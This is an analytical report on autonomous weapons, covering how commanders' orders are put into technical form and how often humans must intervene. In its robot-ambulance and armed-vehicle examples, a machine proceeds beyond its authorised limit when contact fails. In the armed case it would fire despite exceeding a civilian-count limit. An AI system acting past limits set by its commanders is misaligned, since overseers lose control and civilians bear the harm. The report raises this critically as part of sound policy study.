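# Communication between humans and autonomous weapon systems: giving orders and deciding how often people must intervene

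## Autonomous weapons and the two questions of orders and contact

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. To engage means to use force against a target or group of targets. The weapon may be a missile, a ship's gun, a drone, a mine or a piece of software, because autonomy depends on what a weapon does, not on its form. People still build it, load its instructions and release it, which means launching it or switching it on. After release, the operator may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The operator must therefore specify what the weapon should attack or leave alone either in the orders it carries at release or through later contact, which means any exchange of information or orders between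 a person and the weapon after release.

The idea of an autonomous weapon is old. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, counts the anti-personnel mine as one because it explodes when someone steps on it. Many modern weapons do some things automatically without being autonomous in this sense. Conn (2025) lists navigation, obstacle avoidance and the identification of targets among the functions that weapons can now perform alone. The most important functions are selecting a target and attacking it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls the "critical functions". The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2021) draws lessons from existing weapons about how much human control is needed.

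### Four weapons in service

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades. The US policy group ARI names four kinds that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person triggering each shot.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles at close range. The crew switches it on and decides when it may fire by itself. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for air and missile defence, has an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle. The crew chooses the mode, monitors the system and can override it. Patriot does similar work on land for the US Army. Its operators can take back control quickly, which CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) says matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over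 an area in search of a radar to attack. People decide when to launch it and which area it searches, and the weapon finds the radar.

The older systems follow narrow instructions. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) notes that Phalanx and Patriot work within strict parameters they cannot change. ARI describes the code in Aegis and Patriot as fixed IF-THEN rules, in which a given input yields a given output and an engineer can trace why.

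Experts disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. CNAS, a Washington think tank, classes Aegis and Patriot as autonomous weapons under human supervision. Sayler's briefing for the US Congress, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites a Defense Innovation Board report stating that the United States built lethal autonomous weapons in the 1980s and no longer has any. The Board presumably did not count supervised defences. Both accounts are based on the same Pentagon directive, so definitions need to be worded carefully.

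### Three definitions

The US definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Sayler quotes the current version, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026) notes that the directive's glossary defines the operator as a person. The directive distinguishes this from a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that a person has selected, even if it guides itself to them.

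A person may select a group of targets rather than a single one. CNAS gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition selects its own vehicle. The Pentagon still calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

British doctrine from 2017, quoted in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), describes an autonomous system as capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among alternative courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight to do this, though oversight may still be present. According to the doctrine, people will be able to predict an autonomous aircraft's overall activity but perhaps not its individual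 actions.

The newest wording comes from government experts who met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states accepted the experts' text in September 2026. The text is non-binding, The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported, and in November the same states extended their talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV. The experts' earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under that draft, a person setting the parameters of a weapon's targets does not by itself exclude the weapon from the category. Hours before the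 experts adopted the final version, their chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that in his reading the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterization, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session.

Two imaginary weapons bring out the differences.

| Definition | Key words | A gun on fixed rules that fires unattended | A drone that plans from a general order but cannot fire without a person's yes |
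|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | "without further intervention by an operator" | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| UK doctrine, 2017 | "understanding higher-level intent and direction" | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| UN experts, 2026 | "is capable of" | Autonomous | Not autonomous, unless the crew can switch off the need for a yes |

The UK definition of autonomy depends on whether a weapon can interpret orders, while the US definition depends on whether it can operate without human contact.

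The British and US definitions each have a weakness. An earlier version of Sayler's briefing, republished by Defense-Aerospace, takes the British definition to require something like human-level cognition. That standard is so high that a government applying it could operate Phalanx guns and still report that it owns no autonomous weapons. In a written submission to the UN, the United States rejected definitions that depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, partly because technical progress would make them obsolete. The US test is whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. But this puts a mine in the same class as a drone that plans its own attack, so the test doesn't measure how much the machine has to work out for itself.

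The UN wording is closer to the American than to the British, but it still makes it hard to distinguish a group of targets that people chose from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. In den Bosch's example of a chosen group is a particular formation that the attackers had identified. If people specify only a category of objects, the machine chooses among them, and the weapon still fits the UN characterization.

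A strike close to that line has already happened in combat. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a *New York Times* investigation of a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators reportedly directed the drone to the station, and software then appears to have picked out what investigators believe were its propane tanks. The drone was arguably semi-autonomous if the operators had chosen the station itself as the target, but autonomous if they had only chosen a place to look. Investigators cannot determine which from the wreckage, because it depends on what the operators told the drone to do.

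### The path from commander to weapon

Buchan and Tsagourias compare how commanders control soldiers with how they control autonomous cyber weapons. Commanders control soldiers through interpersonal, physical and institutional means, but they control machines only through technical ones. An order to a weapon therefore has to be put into technical form before it reaches the weapon.

The commander tells an operator, in words, what the attack is for and what limits apply. The operator can ask questions, and then turns the words into mission parameters, which limit the weapon's action by settings such as area, duration, target types and number of engagements. Software applies those settings to whatever the sensors detect. In the American search weapons that CNAS describes, the software compares each object with a library of approved targets and does not start an attack if it finds no match.

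The software also contains decisions that engineers, not the commander or the operator, made long beforehand. Buchan and Tsagourias quote the US Defense Science Board, which said in 2012 that software "embodies the designed limits" on what people have delegated to the computer. An operator may never have seen some of those limits written down.

Information comes back along the same path. The system turns sensor readings into a symbol or picture on the operator's screen, and the operator reports what the screen shows to the commander. Each step loses some detail, in both directions. For example, a commander's order not to attack ambulances works only if the operator can find a setting for it, the target library separates ambulances from army trucks, and the sensor can detect the difference at that distance and in that light.

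Most communication takes place before release, when people have time to load and check the settings. During the mission, if a link exists, the weapon can transmit its position, condition and sensor data, and people can send a new limit, a different target or a recall. At the moment of engagement, there is usually only time for the weapon to propose a target and a person to give a short answer.

That short answer can work in two ways. In approval mode the weapon may not engage until a person says yes, while in veto mode it engages unless a person says no in time. Many writers call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", though Outlook India cautions that these are not agreed legal categories. Some weapons offer both modes. A Patriot crew, for example, may approve each shot in quiet hours and switch to veto mode in a heavy raid. CNAS points out that the US directive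 requires neither mode, and some weapons have neither. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, listened for submarines once a crew had activated it and released a torpedo at a hostile one with no human oversight.

The choice matters legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on the circumstances of each attack. In approval mode, a person can make them about the target on the screen, while in veto mode a person has until the weapon fires to make them. If contact ends when the weapon is released, someone has to make them beforehand for every target it might encounter.

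### How orders and contact depend on each other

Two questions recur throughout this report: how much an autonomous weapon must interpret an order that is not a rigid specification, and how often people must be in contact with the weapon after its release.

A rigid specification might be to fire at any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed. The machine has to measure, but it has little to interpret. An order to keep a column of vehicles from reaching a bridge does not specify which vehicles belong to the column, whether damaging the road would be enough, or what should happen if refugees are using the same road. Commander's intent, the short statement of purpose that soldiers fall back on when a plan no longer fits, leaves even more open. If the machine does not resolve these questions itself, a person must do so, which requires contact between them.

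After the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small search weapon meant to find mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly out as far as 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but defence leaders refused to field it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon should finish its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or "seek additional human operator input". A data link would have let LOCAAS ask for that input, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack. The Pentagon would not accept those drawbacks or rely on the initial order alone, so it cancelled the weapon.

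The problem gets worse with time. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. For a top speed *v* and elapsed time *t*, this is a circle of radius *vt* and area π*v*²*t*², so doubling the time quadruples the area and makes it more likely that another ship is inside it. A 30-knot ship could be anywhere in about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour, and in about 2,800 after an hour. If a person sent the missile an updated position, the circle would shrink again.

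The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a similar argument from Ireland's delegate at the Geneva talks, that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it ranges. Ireland therefore feared that any wording that exempts a weapon because a person once chose its target, however long ago, would create a loophole.

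A weapon may need more contact with people later if its orders leave more open, and people must settle more in the orders if less contact will be possible. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is an extreme case. Buchan and Tsagourias note that it could not communicate with its makers once inside, because the plant had no connection to the internet. Its makers had to decide everything beforehand, down to the specific models of Siemens controller it looked for. The designers of the CAPTOR mine had the same difficulty, but their task was easier because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects in the deep water where it lay, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were.

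Systems with rigid orders tend to need less supervision, but there are exceptions. The Patriot missile system follows rigid rules and still needs close supervision, because a friendly aircraft can fly into range at any moment and the system may mistake it for a threat. How much contact a system needs depends as much on how fast its surroundings change as on how much the order leaves open. A mine in empty water can go months without contact under an order that would be reckless for a missile battery beside an air corridor.

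Contact is also least reliable where armed forces most want weapons that can operate without it. ARI considers operations under jamming the strongest military case for autonomy, because a weapon that cannot act alone is useless there. But jamming also prevents anyone from recalling the weapon if the order turns out to be wrong.

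## Deciding what the order must contain

If nobody can recall a weapon, it has only its orders to act on. Whoever writes them has to decide how much to spell out. Existing orders written for people are a poor guide because they leave most things out.

### What people leave unsaid

Suppose a company commander tells a lieutenant to hold a crossroads until dawn and let no vehicles through. The commander hasn't explained why the crossroads matters, so the lieutenant doesn't know whether to stay if the enemy takes another road. The commander also hasn't made an exception for ambulances or for the company's own patrol, which is due back at three, or said whether the crossroads is worth losing half the platoon. A competent lieutenant would search the ambulance and wave it on, let the patrol in, and radio the commander about the other questions, while a machine that applied the order literally would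 stop both the ambulance and the patrol.

Researchers call the part of a commander's intent that is written or spoken explicit intent, and the rest implicit intent. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces implicit intent to the expectations, beliefs and values that people pick up in military service and outside it. Implicit intent includes how much force a unit considers normal. Soldiers in a Nordic battle group may take it for granted that the level of violence should be low, while partners from other countries would need to be told.

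An order has to include more when the recipient shares less background with the person giving it. A machine shares very little, which suggests that its orders should be the longest. But Holder warns that preparing a robot could take so much work that it would cancel the benefit of having one. The person writing the order therefore has to choose which background the machine needs for the task.

### Mission command and the commander's intent

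Armies handle the problem among people through mission command, in which superiors say what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. Small Wars Journal (2021) traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff in the mid-19th century. German doctrine adopted it in 1888 under the name *Auftragstaktik*. Commanders knowingly gave up some control. In return, they expected subordinates to act when something unforeseen happened, and subordinates could count on their support for any decision made in good faith.

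US doctrine lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Mission orders state the result to achieve but leave open how to achieve it. Disciplined initiative means acting without new instructions while keeping to what the commander wants.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, under which nobody can exercise mission command without the commander's intent. This intent consists of the operation's purpose, method and end state. The US Army's version has "key tasks" in place of method.

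For the crossroads, the purpose might be to keep enemy reserves away from a bridge while the brigade withdraws over it. The method would be a roadblock, with no fighting in the neighboring village. The end state would be the brigade across the river by dawn, the village unharmed and the platoon able to follow. Knowing this, the lieutenant can deal with most surprises. If the enemy takes another road, for example, the platoon must still keep them from the bridge, even though the crossroads no longer matters.

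Commanders often put too much detail about method into their statements of intent. One brigade commander at Fort Irwin, the US Army's desert training centre in California, wrote a long statement that told each unit which hill to secure and where to block. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied, in effect, that unless this battalion did its job, the next task force couldn't get through. That reply expressed the intent better than the written statement did. Holder cites a 1993 analysis of 97 intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words and often didn't follow the structure that doctrine prescribes.

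Orders that give too little direction also fail. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave brigades an objective and a deadline and left them almost entirely to themselves. At one point, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

A 2007 experiment that Holder describes offers a middle course between the two. Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Readers given priorities agreed more about what the commander wanted and adapted better. This is encouraging for giving orders to machines, because ranked aims are easier to put into technical form than a commander's general outlook.

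### How often subordinates get it right

In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe a problem that battalions share with air traffic control and nuclear plants. A distant supervisor sends plans to people on the spot. When the plans don't cover what happens there, those people must work out what the supervisor intended and adapt the plans accordingly. Shattuck and Woods measured how well US Army officers do this.

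Four active-duty battalions took part: two armour, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The commander had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to their superior. They thought they were only practising how to write orders.

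An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the company was blocked from its assigned task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to settle both cases. Each battalion commander said what he expected the company commanders to do. After they gave their decisions, he judged whether those decisions matched his intent.

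Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these, or 53%, but six of the 17 were doubtful. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander's reasoning was broadly right. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches in 32 decisions, or 34%.

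The time a pair had worked together, which ranged from a week to 21 months, made no visible difference. The company commanders who failed had generally not gone back to the statement of intent. Some kept to their assigned task after an event elsewhere had endangered the battalion's larger aim. Others refused to act without more information, and one ordered a move that there was no time to make. In a few cases the two officers used a doctrinal word, such as "delay", in different senses.

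With 32 decisions, the 95% interval around the 53% runs from about 36% to 69%, and that assumes the decisions were independent, which wasn't quite true. The investigator chose events that would upset the plan, so the results are weak evidence about orders in ordinary conditions. The study judged each decision against what the superior expected, so a company commander with a better idea could count as a failure. Still, these were trained officers of one army, with a full written order, maps and a briefing back to their superior, and somewhere between a third and a half of their decisions matched those expectations.

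The human baseline is therefore lower than critics of autonomous weapons might assume. A machine that misread its commander's intent one time in three would have done better than these officers. But when a captain misreads an order, the damage usually affects only one company, whereas if an engineer misunderstands "delay", every copy of the software will make the same mistake.

### Seven levels of interpretation

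How much an order must spell out depends on how much the machine has to work out for itself. Holder ranks seven types of order, mainly by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge each needs.

| Type | Example | What the robot needs beyond the words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | "Carry this object from point A to point B" | A list of commands, a map and a way to plan a route |
| 2. Ambiguous references | "Go behind the parked car" | Which car, and behind it from whose point of view |
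| 3. Performance conditions | "Go there undetected" | How terrain and lines of sight affect who can see it |
| 4. Determining the task | "Search buildings in area A to identify threats" | What counts as a threat here, where to look, and how sure to be before moving on |
| 5. Adapting the task | Breaking off a search, unprompted, to recover a wounded soldier | Which tasks outrank others, and the signs that a mission has entered a new phase |
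| 6. Several people at once | Two soldiers make conflicting requests | Who has which role, and whose request comes first |
| 7. No regular human input | Choosing its own tasks for a long period to bring about a given end state | A model of risks and rewards, and its own assessment of the situation |

According to Holder, the real test of intent begins at type 4, since up to type 3 a person still tells the robot exactly what to do. The ranking is approximate because a robot that takes orders from several people could also be doing what any of the other types describes. Holder offered the ranking as a framework for developers and left the building of applications to test each type to later research.

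The scale measures how much a system interprets its order, which is separate from whether it has permission to fire. The Harpy loitering munition selects the radar it attacks, yet it belongs near the bottom because its makers decided in advance what counts as a radar. An unarmed scout robot that detects a casualty and changes its own plans belongs at type 5. Anyone judging an order needs to know both where the weapon falls on this scale and how much permission it has to fire. A type 1 weapon may be dangerous because its order is too crude for the place where it is used, and a type 5 weapon may be dangerous because its order relies on knowledge that nobody gave the weapon.

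Holder also lists what people should give a robot explicitly. It needs the task and the reason for it, a map grid shared with the soldiers, the rules of engagement, the relevant parts of the wider plan, and the current positions of friendly, enemy and neutral people. People must also tell it about jobs that always matter in an army even when no order mentions them, such as helping casualties. Holder did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge soon, and thought people would have to write the essential parts of it as rules, such as minimizing harm to humans.

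A robot could ask about an unclear order only if it detected that something was missing, which is hard even for people. Two officers who define "delay" differently, for example, have no reason to ask each other about it.

### Whether a machine can act on intent

In May 2020, Robert Bunker, an adjunct professor at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, largely rejected the use of mission command with armed robots. He wrote in the summary carried by Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command. AUSA, the army association that published his paper, quotes his explanation that no military theorist had imagined armed robots. Bunker assessed each of the seven principles of mission command, and Hepworth and colleagues revised his assessments in April 2026.

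| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Left out of the comparison |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

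Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, gives Bunker's reasons. Competence and risk acceptance suit machines because algorithms can handle both without emotion. Machines can share an understanding of a situation's logic but not of its morality. They can follow intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative when the problem is clearly defined in mathematical terms, but they fall behind people as the situation becomes more complex. Machines cannot develop mutual trust because it is an emotion that grows from shared experience.

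Part of Bunker's objection is dated because its comparison between machines and people drew on chess, Go and poker, which have fixed rules. Machines now take instructions in ordinary language about much less clearly defined matters, and Hepworth and colleagues cite recent advances in AI as one reason for their revision. The moral half of Bunker's objection doesn't depend on the technology in the same way.

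Other writers have been more hopeful. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the same seven principles "a wise approach for employing lethal autonomous weapons". Michael, a US Air Force major, wanted the principles to guide commanders and to keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker, so he disagrees with Bunker less than their verdicts suggest. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1* considers whether staff could translate intent and constraints into rules and parameters and upload them. That might work for situations the commander has foreseen, but intent exists mainly for unforeseen ones.

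### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", a phrase that has dominated the debate, with "meaningful human command". They describe control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They argue that this requires a communication link that an enemy can attack, and that it slows down machines that armies buy for their speed. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the intent and the limits and remains accountable, while the machine chooses its actions within limits that its developers and users have tested and certified. Devitt introduced the phrase in 2023 for a scheme of directives written in advance, but Hepworth and colleagues connect it to mission command.

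An advantage of the proposal is that armies already have the doctrine, training and chain of authority to hold a commander responsible for what a subordinate does out of sight. An approach that depends on someone watching the machine all the time doesn't work when no one can watch it.

The contrast with control is weaker than the two names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that control needn't mean steering a machine remotely. The commander they describe picks the route, sets numerical limits and expects reports, which many people would call control.

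The revised verdicts also have little support. Hepworth and colleagues base them largely on a story about a robot ambulance, whose capabilities they say are fictional. The vehicle acts on its commander's intent because they wrote it that way. The story usefully illustrates what acting on intent would look like, but it isn't evidence that any machine does it.

The deeper objection is that a machine can't understand a mission as a person does. Hepworth and colleagues concede this but credit the machine with a functional model, an internal representation of the mission, its objectives, its constraints and the commander's intent that is good enough to act on. A critic can answer that such a model isn't understanding at all.

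A commander can probably ignore claims about the machine's inner life. A battalion commander can't see inside a captain's head either, and Shattuck and Woods tested understanding by looking at decisions. If a machine passed the same test, a commander would have reason to place some confidence in it.

A practical version of this objection is harder to dismiss. A functional model covers only what its designers represented and what its training happened to include, while the commander's intent is meant for events that nobody foresaw. A person can fall back on general knowledge of the world when the plan no longer applies, but a machine may go on acting just as smoothly in situations its model doesn't cover, and nobody watching would see the difference. Hepworth and colleagues give a harmless example of misleading behaviour, in which soldiers conclude that a supply vehicle has bonded with the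 platoon sergeant because it always follows him, when in fact a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data.

Testing could show how much a given model understands, but hardly any such tests exist. Researchers have measured how well people understand robots, mostly with questionnaires, but Hepworth and colleagues admit that machines' understanding "is neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". That is hard to reconcile with a "yes" on shared understanding. Bunker's "yes and no" seems safer until someone tests machines on something like the 32 decisions.

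Both sides agree that mutual trust is impossible but disagree about how much this matters. Hepworth and colleagues think that one-way confidence in a tested system may be enough if the system is reliable and people keep oversight. This is plausible for a narrow task, since a machine doesn't need a promise of backing before it will take a risk. In the German original, though, trust let a superior leave things unsaid. A machine lacks the subordinate's half of that relationship, so its commander has to write down more.

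### The robot ambulance

The numbers in this story show how even a carefully written order can fail to cover a situation. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. The threat from surface-to-air weapons rules out aircraft, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slower one under trees, and a very well hidden one over steep terrain that might use up its power. The commander chooses the route under the trees.

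The order, given in plain speech, is for the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If the risk of detection rises above its normal limits, the vehicle must report at once. If a detour from the planned route adds more than 5% to the total expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the main points back before setting off.

On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and sends a short message. The commander agrees that this is within the order. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails. It starts the detour anyway and sends a second message saying so. The commander receives this message when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier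 reaches the surgeons.

On an hour-long journey, the 5% limit would be 3 minutes, the slowdown 1.2 to 1.8 minutes, and the 7% detour 4.2 minutes. The detour alone would put the vehicle a little more than a minute over its limit. If the detour is added to the earlier slowdown, the total is 9–10%, or about 6 minutes. The order doesn't specify whether to add them. The limit also applies only when the vehicle leaves the route, so the vehicle could slow down by 3% four times without triggering it.

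A larger gap is that the commander told the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation but didn't say whether it should then wait for an answer, or what it should do if the message failed. Hepworth and colleagues treat 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority and the detour as unapproved, but a literal reader could take the same words as permitting the detour. Their vehicle falls back on the intent, which they summarize as saving the life, staying under cover and avoiding delay.

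The fallback was easy in this case because the casualty was stable, so the vehicle never had to choose between staying hidden and saving a life. If the soldier's blood pressure had collapsed at the fallen tree, the instruction to put concealment first would have worked against the purpose of the trip, and the order does not rank the two. Shattuck and Woods used events of roughly that kind, in which the assigned task diverged from the larger aim, and the officers' decisions often failed to match.

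The commander's approval also matters. Hepworth and colleagues take the late approval as a sign that the vehicle had acted as a good subordinate would. It is some evidence of that, just as it would be if a battalion commander accepted a captain's decision. But it doesn't show that the commander was in control, because the vehicle was already on its way round. The vehicle could at least have turned back if the commander had said no.

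### If the task were an attack

Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command for autonomous weapons and all other military AI. They name intent to harm as the first difference between military and civilian robots, but their example involves no intent to harm.

Suppose the commander sends an armed vehicle to destroy a mortar behind a farmhouse, with an order to report and recommend if it detects more than a set number of civilians nearby. It detects more than that number, but its message doesn't get through. If it followed the same rule as the ambulance, the vehicle would fall back on the purpose of the mission, fire, and send word that it had done so. The commander's answer would arrive too late to stop the shell.

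The harm from a mistake also falls on different people. A longer drive puts the casualty and the unit at risk, and the commander is entitled to accept that risk on their behalf. The people around the farmhouse have not accepted any risk, and the law of armed conflict protects them. If the purpose of the mission can override the limit on civilians, the limit no longer protects them when they need it.

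A vehicle can estimate travel time well, but to count civilians it has to tell who is one, and experts have argued for years about whether a machine can. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for Australia's defence science organization, summarizes the two camps. One holds that only humans can interpret a scene and people's behaviour in it well enough to decide who is a lawful target. The other holds that machines may prove more humane, because they don't panic or take revenge and can hold their fire even when that puts them at risk. Both could be right, since a machine that doesn't panic can still mistake a civilian for a combatant.

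Even a correct count wouldn't be enough, because the legal test is whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no fixed number can settle that for every target. Holder expected that a robot with authority to kill would need to reason far more widely about the priority of each target, the potential for collateral damage, whether to capture or kill, and the effect on the local population. In 2017 Holder did not foresee anyone giving robots that authority in the near term.

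An enemy makes all of this harder because, unlike the tree that fell across the track, it can set out to deceive. A mortar crew may have chosen the farmhouse because of the family inside. Viher describes how an opponent can provoke civilian casualties to anger a population that had stayed out of the fighting and so gain recruits. A weapon that detected only the mortar and fired on it would then serve the enemy's purpose.

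What a weapon should do when a message fails depends on the task, so the commander has to choose the default beforehand and put it in the order. Holding fire can be the wrong choice, because the mortar may go on killing people while the vehicle waits, and a ship that waits for permission to shoot down a missile may be lost.

An order for an attack must therefore state several things that a lieutenant would supply without being asked. It must give the purpose and the end state, so that the weapon can stop when the target no longer matters. It must rank the aims in case they conflict, and list exceptions such as ambulances and returning patrols. It must also separate the limits that the weapon may exceed slightly from those it may not exceed at all. The armed vehicle might reasonably arrive 7% late when its order allowed 5%, but it may not exceed the limit on the number of civilians by even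 a small margin. If the commander expressed both limits in the same way, as the ambulance's order did with time and detection, the vehicle would have no basis for treating them differently.

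## Choosing a form for the order, from fixed settings to plain speech

Once a commander has decided what an order must contain, someone has to put it into a form the weapon can process. The options are fixed settings, named plays, formal languages, directives that authorise decisions in advance, and plain speech that a language model (an AI system trained on text) turns into instructions. They are listed roughly in order of how much they leave to the machine, from least to most.

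To compare the forms an order can take, suppose a platoon tells an uncrewed ground vehicle at 22:00, "Watch the bridge until dawn and stop vehicles crossing." The vehicle, called the sentry, sits at one end of a road bridge and has a camera, a loudspeaker, a radio and a gun. To a machine, "stop" could mean reporting a vehicle, driving onto the road to block it, or firing at it. "Vehicles" might include an ambulance, a farmer's tractor or the platoon's own truck. A car already halfway over may or may not count as crossing. "Dawn" could be a clock time or a light level, and soldiers often count it from nautical twilight, when the sun is still 12 degrees below the horizon, which is often an hour or more before sunrise. The order also gives no instructions for after dawn.

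### Fixed mission parameters

To give the order as mission parameters, the operator fills in fields that the designers provided.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Area | The bridge and 100 metres of road at each end |
| Time | 22:00 to 05:12 |
| Object | Wheeled or tracked vehicle, at least 90% sensor confidence |
| Action | Warn by loudspeaker, block the road, report |
| Engagements allowed | 0 |

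After release, the sentry compares each object in the camera's view with these values and carries out the listed action if everything matches. It can't fire if engagements are at zero.

To fill in the fields, the operator has to settle most of the open questions, such as replacing "dawn" with 05:12 and "stop" with warning and blocking. But this menu has no field for ambulances, so the sentry will block them. It also has no field for the purpose of the watch, so the sentry will keep watching the road even if the enemy starts crossing by boat just upstream.

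Fixed settings can also fail without any sign of a fault. If someone enters the end time in the wrong time zone, the sentry may leave its post hours early. Even a correct setting can fail if the system misidentifies what its sensor detects. Devitt (2023) imagines a ground robot whose software is 95% confident that it sees an enemy truck, when the object is a set of cardboard wheels that the enemy set up as a decoy. The figure measures how well the image fits what the software learned in training, so raising the confidence threshold gives little protection against a good decoy.

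A reviewer can read a whole order in this form in a minute, and two reviewers will understand it the same way.

### Plays

A play is a named procedure that designers and commanders work out together before a mission. The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the idea in the 2000s as a way of delegating to machines. They compared it to a sports team's playbook, which lets a captain call a complicated move in two words because everyone has practised it.

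The operator picks a play by name. The software looks up the tasks that make up the play, fills in default values and works out details such as where to park. The operator can accept the plan or change as much of it as time allows, for instance by setting a value or ruling out an action.

For the bridge, the call might be "Checkpoint, Bridge 4, until 05:12, no firing." The word "checkpoint" could stand for a page of procedure. The sentry hails each vehicle at 80 metres, moves onto the road if the vehicle doesn't slow down, lets anything with medical markings through and reports every contact. The call is shorter than the list of settings but covers more, because the designers had time to plan for cases such as ambulances.

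That compression is also a weakness, because an operator who trained on last year's version, in which the sentry only reported, may not know that it now blocks the road. Shattuck and Woods' officers had the same trouble with "delay". Plays also cover only what their designers expected. If refugees arrive on foot, the operator has to choose the closest matching play and adjust it under pressure, and nobody has rehearsed a heavily adjusted play.

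### Formal languages

A formal language has a fixed vocabulary and fixed rules for combining its words, so people can compose orders that its designers didn't foresee. Battle management languages do this for military orders. C2SIM, an international standard for passing orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robots, breaks an order into parts such as who, what, where and when. The bridge order might become "sentry 7, block, Bridge 4, 22:00 to 05:12". A receiving system can reject an order that lacks a required part, but it can't be relied on to catch such a gap in a spoken sentence. The standard can't specify what a given robot physically does on receiving "block", so whoever connects the robot decides that.

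Temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a system must behave over time, is stricter. Its most common version, linear temporal logic, adds four operators to ordinary logic: always (□), eventually (◇), at the next step (○) and until (U). The formula below is one way to write the bridge order, with → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not".

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| *watch* U *dawn* | The sentry watches until dawn, and dawn does come |
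| □((*vehicle* ∧ ¬*dawn*) → *block*) | Whenever a vehicle approaches before dawn, the sentry blocks the road |
| □(*ambulance* → ¬*block*) | The sentry never blocks an ambulance |
| □(*fire* → *approved*) | The sentry never fires unless a person has approved |

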